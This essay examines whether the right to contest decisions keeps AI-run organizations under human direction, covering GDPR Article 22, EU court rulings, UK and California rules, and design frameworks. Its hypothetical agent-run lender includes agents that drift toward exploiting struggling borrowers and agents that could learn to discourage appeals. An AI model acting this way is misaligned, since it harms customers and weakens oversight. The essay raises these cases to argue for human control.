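# Contestability by design: whether the power to challenge AI-run organizations keeps them under human direction

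## What it means to contest a decision made by an AI-run organization

Contesting a decision means demanding that whoever is responsible for it justify, change or withdraw it. People contest parking fines, exam marks, tax assessments and refused insurance claims, and most societies have set up bodies to hear these challenges, such as courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and complaints departments. A forum is a body like these that hears a challenge and can require a correction.

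Software now makes many decisions that clerks and officials used to make, and governments have begun to include the power to challenge such decisions in their rules for AI. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, asks in its AI Principles for information that enables people "adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". In 2019 the Australian government proposed an AI ethics framework with eight principles, one of which was contestability, the ability to contest a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 of the public submissions on that proposal in *Conceptualising Contestability* and found agreement that contestability is meant to protect individuals, but none on what it consists of. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to contest certain decisions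 that a machine makes alone. Some researchers want to start earlier, with contestability by design, which means building a system and the procedures around it, from planning to use, so that people can challenge it and it can change in response.

Most of this work is about a single decision system, such as a credit score or a filter for job applications. When AI systems do the work of a whole organization, contestability should still put right the wrongs done to particular people, but it should also help keep the organization under human direction.

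### Organizations run by AI

An AI-run organization is a company, agency or unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions, with few or no people involved in the daily work. Small ones exist. In November 2026, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI announced that Steve-001, its network of AI agents (programs that use other software to carry out long tasks on their own), was running three small digital businesses that the startup had bought. According to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), the plan was for AI to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

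*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how two agents at one of the businesses got stuck on a routine website update. Each kept handing the task back to the other, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. The network eventually changed its own rules, and a coordinating agent now steps in when agents disagree. Nobody outside the business had reason to care about this change, but an organization that can rewrite its rule for website updates can presumably also rewrite its rule for refunds, which would matter a good deal to customers.

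Skyfall's businesses keep a person at the top. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes a possible next step, a firm with no human employees and an AI chief executive that sets the strategy, but says the idea is still conceptual. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect such firms to grow large. The obstacles that limit the growth of human firms seem specific to humans, and if agents coordinate more efficiently than people, a few big firms could operate across many industries. This is still theory, but if it proved right, customers turned away by one of these firms would have fewer competitors to go to, so challenging the decision would matter more.

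An affected party is anyone whose interests a decision touches, whether or not that person is a customer or user of the organization. For example, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup run almost entirely by AI agents, and hired a human intern. The intern's supervisor was Megan, the agent serving as head of sales and marketing (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). The intern was not a customer, but Megan's decisions could still harm the intern. Much of the research literature uses the narrower term "decision subjects", meaning the individuals an algorithm makes decisions about. That term leaves out the parent who guaranteed a loan, or the shopkeeper whose customers can no longer borrow.

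### A lender staffed by agents

Suppose a lender handles 100,000 loan applications a year. AI agents score the applicants, write the letters, answer the complaints and adjust the scoring rule as repayments come in. A board of three people sets a profit target and nothing else. The lender approves 70,000 applications and refuses 30,000. Of those refusals, 3,000 are wrong by the lender's own standard, because the applicants were likely enough to repay. The other 27,000 are correct by that standard, though the standard itself may not be a good one.

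One of the people refused is a self-employed decorator. Suppose first that she earned 31,000 last year but the lender's file has 13,000. She can challenge the case, meaning the single decision about her. She asks the lender to correct the figure and decide again, and if it does, nothing else about the lender needs to change.

Now suppose the lender corrects the figure and refuses her again, because its scoring rule excludes people with irregular incomes. She can no longer point to an error in her file, but she can challenge the rule itself, on the ground that many irregular earners pay their debts. If she is right, her objection holds for every irregular earner who applies, including those who never complain.

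The aim is the purpose that the organization pursues. Suppose the agents have learned that borrowers who eventually repay, but late and with penalty fees, bring in more money than those who repay on time, and have steered lending towards people who will struggle to repay. Somebody might object that a lender should not make its money this way. The people with the most reason to object are among the 70,000 whom the lender approved, so they have no refusal to appeal. The board did not choose this purpose either. The agents arrived at it as a way to reach a numerical target that the board had set.

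Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, model an automated decision as a comparison. Simplified, the lender approves an applicant if *p*(*x*) > *t*, where *x* is what it has on file about her, *p* is the model that estimates her chance of repaying, and *t* is the threshold that estimate must exceed. A challenge to the wrong income is about *x*, one to the treatment of irregular earners is about *p*, and one to the lender's general strictness is about *t*. The lender's aim, meaning why it wants the estimate and what it intends to do with it, is not in the formula.

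Freiesleben and colleagues consider only challenges that hold a decision maker to its own principles and its own *t*. They grant that people can also challenge the principles and *t* themselves. For example, a student accused of cheating with AI might argue that schools should not penalize its use in exams at all. Their reason for the restriction is practical. Few disputes reach a court, most end in negotiation, and a decision maker that means to keep its principles should give way to someone who shows that it has broken them. This helps the decorator with the wrong figure in her file, but not a borrower who thinks the principles themselves are bad.

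Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw the boundary in a similar place. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision maker revoke a past decision. They treat whether a model should be used on a whole population as a separate question, which they call justification. Developers and institutions bear the burden of proof for justification, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote separate the two tasks because they call for different information, which is sensible for someone choosing what kind of explanation to send with a refusal letter. But as a definition of contestation, this would exclude any challenge to a rule or an aim, whatever the challenge achieved. A wider definition, under which people can contest cases,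 rules and aims, leaves open how far their challenges get.

Even broad lists of what people may contest tend to leave out purpose. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on Australian administrative law, under which people challenge government decisions, for questions that a designer of an appeals process should ask. One is which parts of a decision people may contest. The candidates include the output, the inputs, the training data, the decision rules and the process that produced the model. The paper describes the list as open-ended, so purpose could be added, but someone listing the parts of the software would miss it because it is not one of them.

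### Recourse, explanation and consultation

Three other things that an organization can offer people look like contestation and often travel under its name.

The concept closest to contestation is recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time while accepting that the present one was correct. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as the ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Their method searches for the easiest change in a person's circumstances that would turn a refusal into an approval, leaving out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. They call the resulting list of changes a flipset. In their illustration, a person denied credit might go from five credit cards to three, or cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. If the search finds no such change, the method proves that nothing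 the person could do would get an approval from the model, which is useful to an auditor.

Because the definition describes the rest as "fixed", only things on the applicant's side can change. For the decorator, recourse might be advice to take a salaried job. That advice could be accurate and even kind, but her objection was that she should not need one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that recourse usually begins after somebody has already decided what counts as the favourable result, whether that is credit, admission or a job.

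Researchers use these terms in different ways. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, use "recourse" for any dependable way of getting an unfavourable decision reversed, and they distinguish two kinds. If a file records a default on a loan that the person in fact repaid, she can have the file corrected, which they call appeal. If the default is real, she can improve her finances, which they call recourse narrowly conceived. The narrow sense is the usual one in computer science, and it is the one that contrasts with contestation. In their terms, the decorator whose income was recorded wrongly has an appeal. Both remedies take the rule as given, so the decorator with the right income but the wrong kind of job has neither unless she changes her job.

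Huang and Grote add that seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different facts. A person seeking recourse needs to know what she can change. The facts that make a decision contestable are often ones she cannot change, such as her race or sex, so a lender that reports only what applicants can change could satisfy every request for recourse without disclosing that it discriminates. Someone seeking recourse also trusts the model and wants guidance from it, while someone contesting a decision suspects an error that the organization may prefer to hide.

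To challenge a decision, a person usually needs an explanation of how or why it was made. When a Houston school district ended teachers' contracts based on a statistical score, twelve teachers went to court, arguing that they could not meaningfully challenge the decision because the company behind the score kept its source code and methods secret. But a person can understand a refusal and still have nobody to take it to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore also calls for a channel that people can find and use, an impartial reconsideration within a set time, and a remedy. At the invented lender, it is doubtful that the reconsideration would be impartial, because the agents that answer complaints belong to the same organization as the agents that wrote the rule, and the same profit target governs both.

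Consultation happens before a system exists. The legal scholar Marco Almada, whose work Lyons and colleagues discuss, proposes that a representative sample of stakeholders help design the system, which should expose risks early and leave less to contest later. Almada reasonably counts this as part of contestability by design, but it differs from contestation because participants are judging a plan and don't yet know which of them the system will refuse. The plan also goes out of date quickly in an AI-run organization. If the lender had consulted a panel of irregular earners in January and its agents had adjusted the scoring rule every week since, the rule the panel approved would no longer be in use by summer.

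### Human direction

An organization is under human direction when people both set its aims and rules and are able to change them. The lender's board has set an aim of sorts and could set a different one, but it did not write the scoring rule, does not follow changes to it, and may not know that there is anything to change.

A stricter idea from the philosophy of technology, meaningful human control, helps identify what is missing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions for it, using weapons as their main example. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its conduct must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who is in a position to understand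 both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. They acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still pursue bad goals.

The lender might decide every case accurately under rules that no person has examined, so accurate decisions do not show that it is under human direction. Its customers would still live under a power they do not control, which republican political theorists call domination. Close human supervision, in turn, does not guarantee correct decisions, since a closely supervised lender will still make mistakes.

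Suppose all 3,000 wrongly refused applicants appeal and win, so the lender makes 3,000 more loans. Next year another 100,000 people apply. Unless the successful appeals have led to a change in the scoring rule, the agents will refuse irregular earners as before and seek profit in the same ways. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a systemic fault such as a discriminatory bias, and they suggest audits to find such faults. The successful appeals could also serve as evidence about the rule, if somebody collects them and has the authority to act on them. Does correcting individual decisions ever change an organization's rules and aims?

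## The legal view: a right for each person to contest

Lawyers who favour an individual right to contest would reply that correcting a decision is worth doing even if nothing else changes. On this view, the lender owes a correction to the decorator with the wrong income on file, even if hers were the only application it ever got wrong.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) make this case for the United States. They observe that most American proposals for regulating AI address whole systems in advance, for instance by requiring audits or a written assessment of likely harms. The European Union does the same, but it also gives individuals rights they can use themselves, including a right to contest. Kaminski and Urban want American law to add such a right, modeled on due process, to its system-wide rules.

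### Why give the right to individuals

Due process is the constitutional principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes something away from a person. The lecture slides *contestability and law* illustrate it with *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City had ended John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. He and others sued and won. The Court ruled that the city had to let recipients answer the case against them before it stopped paying. An impartial official who had taken no part in the original decision had to hear them and give reasons.

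The US Constitution does not require any of this of private lenders, and nobody has a right to a loan as Kelly had a right to his benefits. Kaminski and Urban therefore look at existing schemes that require private firms to hear large numbers of challenges. Under one of these, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who spots a wrong charge has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles. Until then, the company cannot try to collect the disputed amount. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, so both sides know what they are arguing about. Private firms can evidently run such a procedure for very large numbers of customers, though a wrong charge is much simpler to dispute than a prediction about whether someone will repay.

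Another argument for the right is dignity. An organization that listens to a loan applicant and answers what she said treats her as a person to whom it owes reasons, even if it still refuses the loan. This may be harder to achieve when an AI runs the lender. Its complaints agent could answer every letter patiently and in detail, and many applicants would still feel that nobody had heard them.

The argument from accuracy is easier to check. A person usually knows things about herself that a file omits or gets wrong. The same lecture slides describe an advisory committee that the US health department convened in 1972, whose report became the foundation for later privacy legislation. Its principles included accuracy and a right to correct wrong entries. An auditor might reasonably call 3,000 wrong refusals a good result for a lender of that size, and the audit would not reveal that the decorator's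 refusal was one of them. She can point out the error in a single letter. This is probably the best reason to have both kinds of rule, since even a system that passes every audit will make some mistakes, and the people harmed need a way to challenge them.

However, people whom the lender wrongly refused often don't know it, so many of them will never contest the decision. Reviews can also add mistakes. If a reviewer gives way to applicants who argue well, some people will get loans they cannot repay. The lender also has to pay for reviewers and for its scoring model out of the same budget, so money spent on reviewers can't go toward a better model, which would help everyone the present one misjudges, including those who never complain.

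### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European rule began in France, with a 1978 law on data processing, files and freedoms. It barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. Because the right covered reasoning, someone with an irregular income could, on the face of it, have contested the rule against irregular earners even if their file was accurate.

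In 1995 the EU took up the idea in Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, which instructed member states to write it into their own laws. People gained a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. One exception allowed a firm to automate a decision about a contract if it granted the applicant's request or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for her to give her point of view. The article contained no right to contest, so a lender could arguably have complied by reading the decorator's letter and refusing her again.

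The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly across the EU. It added the right to contest and the right to have a human intervene. But Article 22 lets people contest "the decision", whereas the French law had let them contest the reasoning. The European text mentions only the individual case, not the rule or the aim behind it.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the right applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the lender's 30,000 refusals qualify.

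For ordinary organizations, the main difficulty in applying Article 22 is deciding whether a decision is "solely" automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require real oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk simply approves whatever the computer proposes. An AI-run organization has nobody in its daily work, so almost every significant decision it makes about a person is solely automated, and Article 22 applies to it more clearly than to any other kind of organization.

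Article 22(2) then allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception. Consent is a weaker basis because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who must tick a box before the lender will consider her application has little choice.

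When an organization relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person can obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller" (the organization that decides how and why to use the data), express her point of view and contest the decision. That provision does not mention decisions authorised by law, such as an automated tax assessment. Read literally, it leaves those decisions with whatever safeguards the authorising law contains. The Court of Justice of the EU has narrowed this difference by reading the GDPR's preamble into the exception. A law that authorises automated decisions must now also provide at least human intervention and a chance for the person to express her view and challenge the decision.

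Because the right to contest requires human intervention, it sets a rough minimum on how many people an AI-run organization needs. Suppose one in ten of the people the lender refuses asks for a human review, and each review takes half an hour. That comes to 3,000 reviews and 1,500 hours, most of a full-time working year. The three board members could not do this in their spare time, so the lender would have to hire someone or pay a person elsewhere to act for it.

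When the lender's agents adjust the scoring rule, they have not yet decided anything about a particular applicant, so nobody has a decision to contest under Article 22 until the new rule is applied to them. The right also belongs only to the person whose data the organization processes, so the shopkeeper whose customers can no longer borrow is affected but has no claim.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

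For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) prohibits solely automated decisions outside the exceptions or only gives each person a right to object, which would let the organization carry on until somebody does. If it is a prohibition, the lender must establish that an exception applies before it decides the first of its 100,000 applications. With only a right to object, the lender can automate all the decisions and deal separately with the few hundred people who object.

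The wording favours reading paragraph 1 as a right that individuals must invoke, since it uses the word "right" and appears in the chapter on individuals' rights. The EU's directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, expressly prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless a law authorises them, so the legislators could have written an express prohibition into the GDPR if they had wanted one.

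But the rest of Article 22 makes little sense on that reading. Someone who has objected to an automated decision has not given explicit consent to it, so the consent exception would almost never apply. And if an objection already entitled people to a human decision, a separate right to human intervention would add little. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the matter in 2023 by describing Article 22(1) as a "prohibition in principle" that nobody has to invoke individually. A regulator can therefore act against the lender without waiting for a complaint, which helps people who would never have complained. The exceptions are still wide enough for most automated lending to continue.

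### What the SCHUFA judgment gives a challenger

The 2023 case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman, called OQ in the court papers, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

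If SCHUFA was right about that, OQ had no effective way to contest the score. The bank that had made the decision usually could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, had not made the decision. The German court that referred the case to Luxembourg was worried about this gap. It had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score as the decision. A credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it calculates someone's probability of repaying and a third party "draws strongly" on that value in deciding whether to deal with that person. OQ could therefore direct her demands at SCHUFA, which had the information she wanted. Article 22's prohibition also applied to SCHUFA unless an exception covered its scoring, and the Court left the German court to check whether German law provided one.

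This result is useful for challenging AI-run organizations, which tend to divide work among many agents and suppliers. One agent might estimate the applicant's chance of repaying, another compare the estimate with a threshold, and a third write the letter. After SCHUFA, a separate company that runs the scoring agent would find it hard to argue that it merely prepares a decision made by others. But whether the judgment applies depends on how strongly the later step relies on the score, which applicants can't easily find out. A bank that combines a score with six other factors might truthfully say that it does not draw strongly on any of them.

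OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. The Court ruled in December 2023, and the case still had to go back to Germany.

### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment adds

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment, but the agency provided no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so.

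CK went back to court, and the judge in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said it included the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have checked whether the agency had used the method it described.

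The Court of Justice of the EU did not go so far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but it confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which some lawyers had doubted. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The organization must therefore explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" in a form that an ordinary person can follow, however complex the system is. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation.

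Organizations also can no longer refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. One that wants to withhold information to protect a secret or other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit a law like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

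So a challenger can now learn something about the rule as well as about her own file. How much she learns depends on how the organization explains its decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. Suppose the lender marks irregular earners down instead of excluding them outright. It could truthfully tell the decorator that she would have got the loan with an income of 45,000, or that she would have got it with her current income and a salaried job. Only the explanation about the job would show her that there is a rule worth contesting, so a lender that wants to avoid a challenge has good reason to give her the explanation about income. Huang and Grote's worry that recourse can satisfy people without revealing what is wrong with a decision applies here as well.

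### The law in December 2026

The most direct threat to Article 22 came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the Commission wanted to cut businesses' compliance costs. The package would have turned Article 22(1) from a right into a list of the situations in which an organization may decide by machine alone. It would also have specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. This would have helped the lender a great deal, because people can assess loan applications, and an applicant could otherwise argue that automation is convenient but not necessary. The right to contest in Article 22(3) would have stayed.

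National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, were not persuaded. In February they discussed a revised draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the early compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council announced its formal negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Article 22 remains as it was in 2018, though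 the Parliament could still bring back the Commission's changes.

Britain has already dropped its general prohibition on solely automated significant decisions, except for those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. In other cases, an organization may automate a significant decision without fitting it into one of the old exceptions, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The government can adjust the details by regulation.

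The British version relies on contestation more heavily than the European one. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary before using it, so applicants are now protected mostly by their ability to object afterwards. In return, the right to contest covers every significant automated decision, including those that a law authorises. Britain is therefore a useful test of whether an individual right is a sufficient safeguard, because other rules support it less there.

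Under California regulations, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions about housing, jobs, lending, education or healthcare must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. These duties begin in January 2027 for businesses already using such technology. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to change the decision. This is more specific than anything in Article 22. But the California privacy statute does not apply to personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so a consumer lender may be exempt from much of this.

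Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right, to demand an explanation. It applies when an organization has based a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human made the final decision. The organization must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not require it to reconsider.

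The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, a regulation amending the Act came into force a week earlier and postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so its own date appears to hold, but an organization could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that chapter applies, and so it has nothing to explain.

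### What Article 22 leaves unsettled

Article 22(3) does not specify who should hear a challenge. The human who intervenes acts for the organization, and the article does not require this person to be independent or even to decide the challenge. In *Goldberg*, by contrast, the official could not have taken part in the decision under review. Brazil requires even less than the EU. Its 2018 data protection law originally promised human review, but an amendment removed those words, so one automated system may now review another. In the EU, a person who gets no remedy from the organization can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *SCHUFA* that courts must fully review the authority's decision on such a complaint. The authority and the courts are therefore the independent forum, though most challenges begin with the organization and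 presumably end there.

The GDPR also does not contain a standard for judging a challenge. A reviewer could check whether the lender applied its own rule correctly. The decorator whose income was recorded wrongly would then win, and the one with an irregular income would lose. The reviewer could instead ask whether the rule is reasonable, or ignore the rule and decide afresh whether to lend. Article 22 allows all three approaches. Other legal requirements fill part of this gap. Discrimination law forbids some rules, and other parts of the GDPR require organizations to keep personal data accurate, collect it for legitimate purposes, and not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

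This requirement about purposes might be used to challenge the lender's aim. Applicants supplied their details so that the lender could judge whether they would repay, and it used those details to find people who would pay late and run up penalty fees. A regulator might well find the two purposes incompatible. But the argument concerns how the lender uses data, so it would not apply to a lender that found profitable late payers without reusing anyone's details.

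The effect of a successful challenge on other people is the least settled. If the irregular earner persuades a reviewer that her refusal was unreasonable, Article 22 does not oblige the lender to reopen earlier refusals or to treat the next irregular earner differently. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes rights for groups to contest AI systems, which would address the rule behind such refusals more directly. A data protection authority has stronger powers than an internal reviewer and can order an organization to change how it processes data, or to stop. A court can also change the legal position of people who never complained. SCHUFA argued that OQ's dispute was over because it had already erased her score, but the Court answered the question anyway. Courts across the EU now have to treat such scores as decisions when lenders rely on them heavily, a requirement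 that might not exist if SCHUFA had given OQ what she wanted in 2018.

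## The design view: building systems so that they can be challenged

People can have a legal right to contest a decision and still be unable to contest it effectively. Suppose the decorator with the irregular income invokes Article 22 and the lender has someone review her refusal. The reviewer finds a score and a letter in her file. The agents have changed the scoring rule six times since the refusal and kept no copies of the old versions, so the reviewer cannot find out why they refused her.

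On the design view, a right to appeal is useless unless the people who built the system prepared it for appeals. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, starts from two weaknesses in the right to human intervention. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made without human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may bring new biases. Almada concludes that a means of contesting must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. In a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, the minimum is a system that lets "users and third parties" seek human intervention effectively. Third parties could include the shopkeeper who has no claim under Article 22.

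### Before and after a decision

Almada wants humans to be able to intervene before a decision as well as after it. Someone who objects afterwards knows what happened to her and has a strong reason to pursue her objection. But by then the developers have chosen the data, the model and the goal, and they will be reluctant to reopen those choices for one person.

People who object beforehand can dispute choices that are still open. They might ask why the lender treats a salary as evidence of reliability when it could look at five years of rent payments. If they win that argument, the rule against irregular earners never comes into force and nobody has to appeal against it. They can also question the purpose of the business. But they have to predict the harm. Nobody could have objected in advance to the lender's preference for late payers, which the agents developed only after lending began.

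The lender's scoring rule changes every week, and no panel of borrowers will meet that often to review each change before it takes effect. A workable arrangement might let the agents make small adjustments freely but require a hearing before they exclude a whole category of applicants.

### Arguing with a decision

A lender could meet Almada's minimum by having someone glance at each contested refusal. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that this would not be contestation. Article 22 lists the right to contest separately from the rights to human intervention and to express a view, so it should give people more than those two do. Sarra looks for the difference in Roman law, where *litis contestatio* was the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for a judge. On this account, contesting a decision means arguing against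 it in a procedure that requires the other side to respond and ends in a judgment. The person contesting needs a hearing, a chance to present evidence and an impartial decision.

The decorator also needs information, and Sarra distinguishes information about how a machine reached a result from a reason why the result is right. The lender could disclose every weight in its model and so show exactly how it calculated her score, but somebody would still have to justify counting an unsteady income against her. Sarra adds that anyone who hands such decisions to machines must be ready to answer for the basic choices behind the arrangement, including the choice of an opaque tool. A single refused applicant could then question the lender's rule and perhaps its aim, which is more than the wording of Article 22 clearly allows.

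*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) is less demanding about information. It points out that people can challenge a decision without fully understanding how a system made it. This seems right in many cases. The decorator, for example, doesn't need to understand the model to show that she has never missed a payment.

Sarra also describes a trap that an AI-run organization could easily set, even by accident. The text of Article 22 does not clearly prevent a company from automating its complaints procedure. An agent's reply to a complaint would be another automated decision, which the applicant could contest, and a second agent could then answer the new complaint. The applicant can end this by asking for a human. But once a human has looked at the case, the company could argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the right to contest it has lapsed.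 The company could exploit this by telling a manager to confirm every decision. Even a conscientious manager will tend to confirm, because overruling a machine that is usually right means explaining to the company why it is wrong this time.

Sarra proposes treating a decision that a human merely confirms as the machine's, so that the applicant can still contest it. The applicant would lose that right only if the human changed the result. This is one scholar's interpretation, but without something like it, a lender could defeat the right to contest by hiring one employee to approve whatever the machine decides.

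### Five features and six practices

Almada and Sarra explain why a system should be open to challenge but offer little guidance on how to build one. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) includes a framework that collects practical proposals from the research literature. The framework, which Alfrink first published with three colleagues in 2022, consists of five features that a system should have and six practices for the people who develop and run it.

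| Element | What it involves | Who uses it, or when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Features** | | |
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as an outside system that checks its decisions and refers disagreements to a person | Developers build them in |
| Interactive control | A way to correct or override a decision, or to add information that the system lacked | Mainly the staff in charge of the system, sometimes the person affected |
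| Explanations | An account of how the system reached a decision and why the organization considers it a good one | Staff and the person affected |
| Requests for human review | A chance to argue one's case to someone with the authority to change the decision | The person affected, or someone acting for her |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documents and performance figures about the whole system | People affected and outside bodies |
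| **Practices** | | |
| Safeguards in advance | Predicting harms, and refusing to accept a system that people cannot contest | Planning |
| Agonistic development | Continuing argument between developers and the people affected over data, models and values | Design and the collection of data |
| Quality assurance during development | Testing for bias and gathering feedback before launch | Building and testing |
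| Quality assurance after deployment | Monitoring for unfair results and misuse, and learning from appeals | Deployment and monitoring |
| Risk mitigation | Teaching users what the system can and cannot do | Every stage |
| Third-party oversight | Examination by regulators, civil society groups and trusted intermediaries | Every stage |

"Agonistic" comes from a school of political theory, associated with Chantal Mouffe, that regards conflict as a permanent and healthy part of democracy. Developers who follow it give the people affected a place to keep arguing about what makes a good borrower, and treat each settlement as provisional, because they do not expect those people to agree on one correct model.

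At the lender, a built-in safeguard might be a second scoring model, run by an outside body, that checks every refusal. Suppose it would have approved 5,000 of the 30,000 people refused, including 2,000 of the 3,000 refused wrongly. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each disagreement would need 2,500 hours and could correct 2,000 decisions without anyone having to complain. The other 1,000 people wrongly refused would still have to appeal. If both models had learned from the same repayment records, they would probably share a bias against irregular earners and seldom disagree about them.

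Explanations depend on good records. Under the framework, an organization should store the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules as they stood when it made each decision. With these records, the reviewer could rerun the decorator's application under the old rule.

Groups as well as individuals should be able to request a review, because most appeal procedures deal with decisions one at a time. The framework suggests publicizing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. Two hundred irregular earners who have always paid their debts are evidence against the rule, even though any one of them may look like an exception.

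After deployment, the organization should use appeals to improve the system. One proposal is to tie a model's training rewards to appeals. This might work for a simple classifier, but it could go wrong at the lender. If the lender's agents lost reward for every successful appeal, they could learn to make fewer mistakes or to write letters that discourage people from appealing. Either would reduce the number of successful appeals, so someone outside the lender would have to find out which had happened.

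The lender's aim is the hardest to challenge with these design measures. Tools for scrutiny help most, because they should let an outsider trace how the organization's high-level objectives shaped its code. At the lender, an outsider could trace how the board's profit target led to the preference for late payers, if the agents had recorded the steps in between.

The framework draws on a small number of academic papers, many of them theoretical. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet validated it. It is best read as a list of reasonable proposals, with little evidence so far about which ones work.

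### The claim about human control

This literature also makes the larger claim that contestability ensures human control over automated systems. Human intervention is supposed to provide that control. Controllers can correct a decision before it takes effect, and they must answer people who object to it later. Alfrink and colleagues add arenas for debate between the people affected and those who operate the system.

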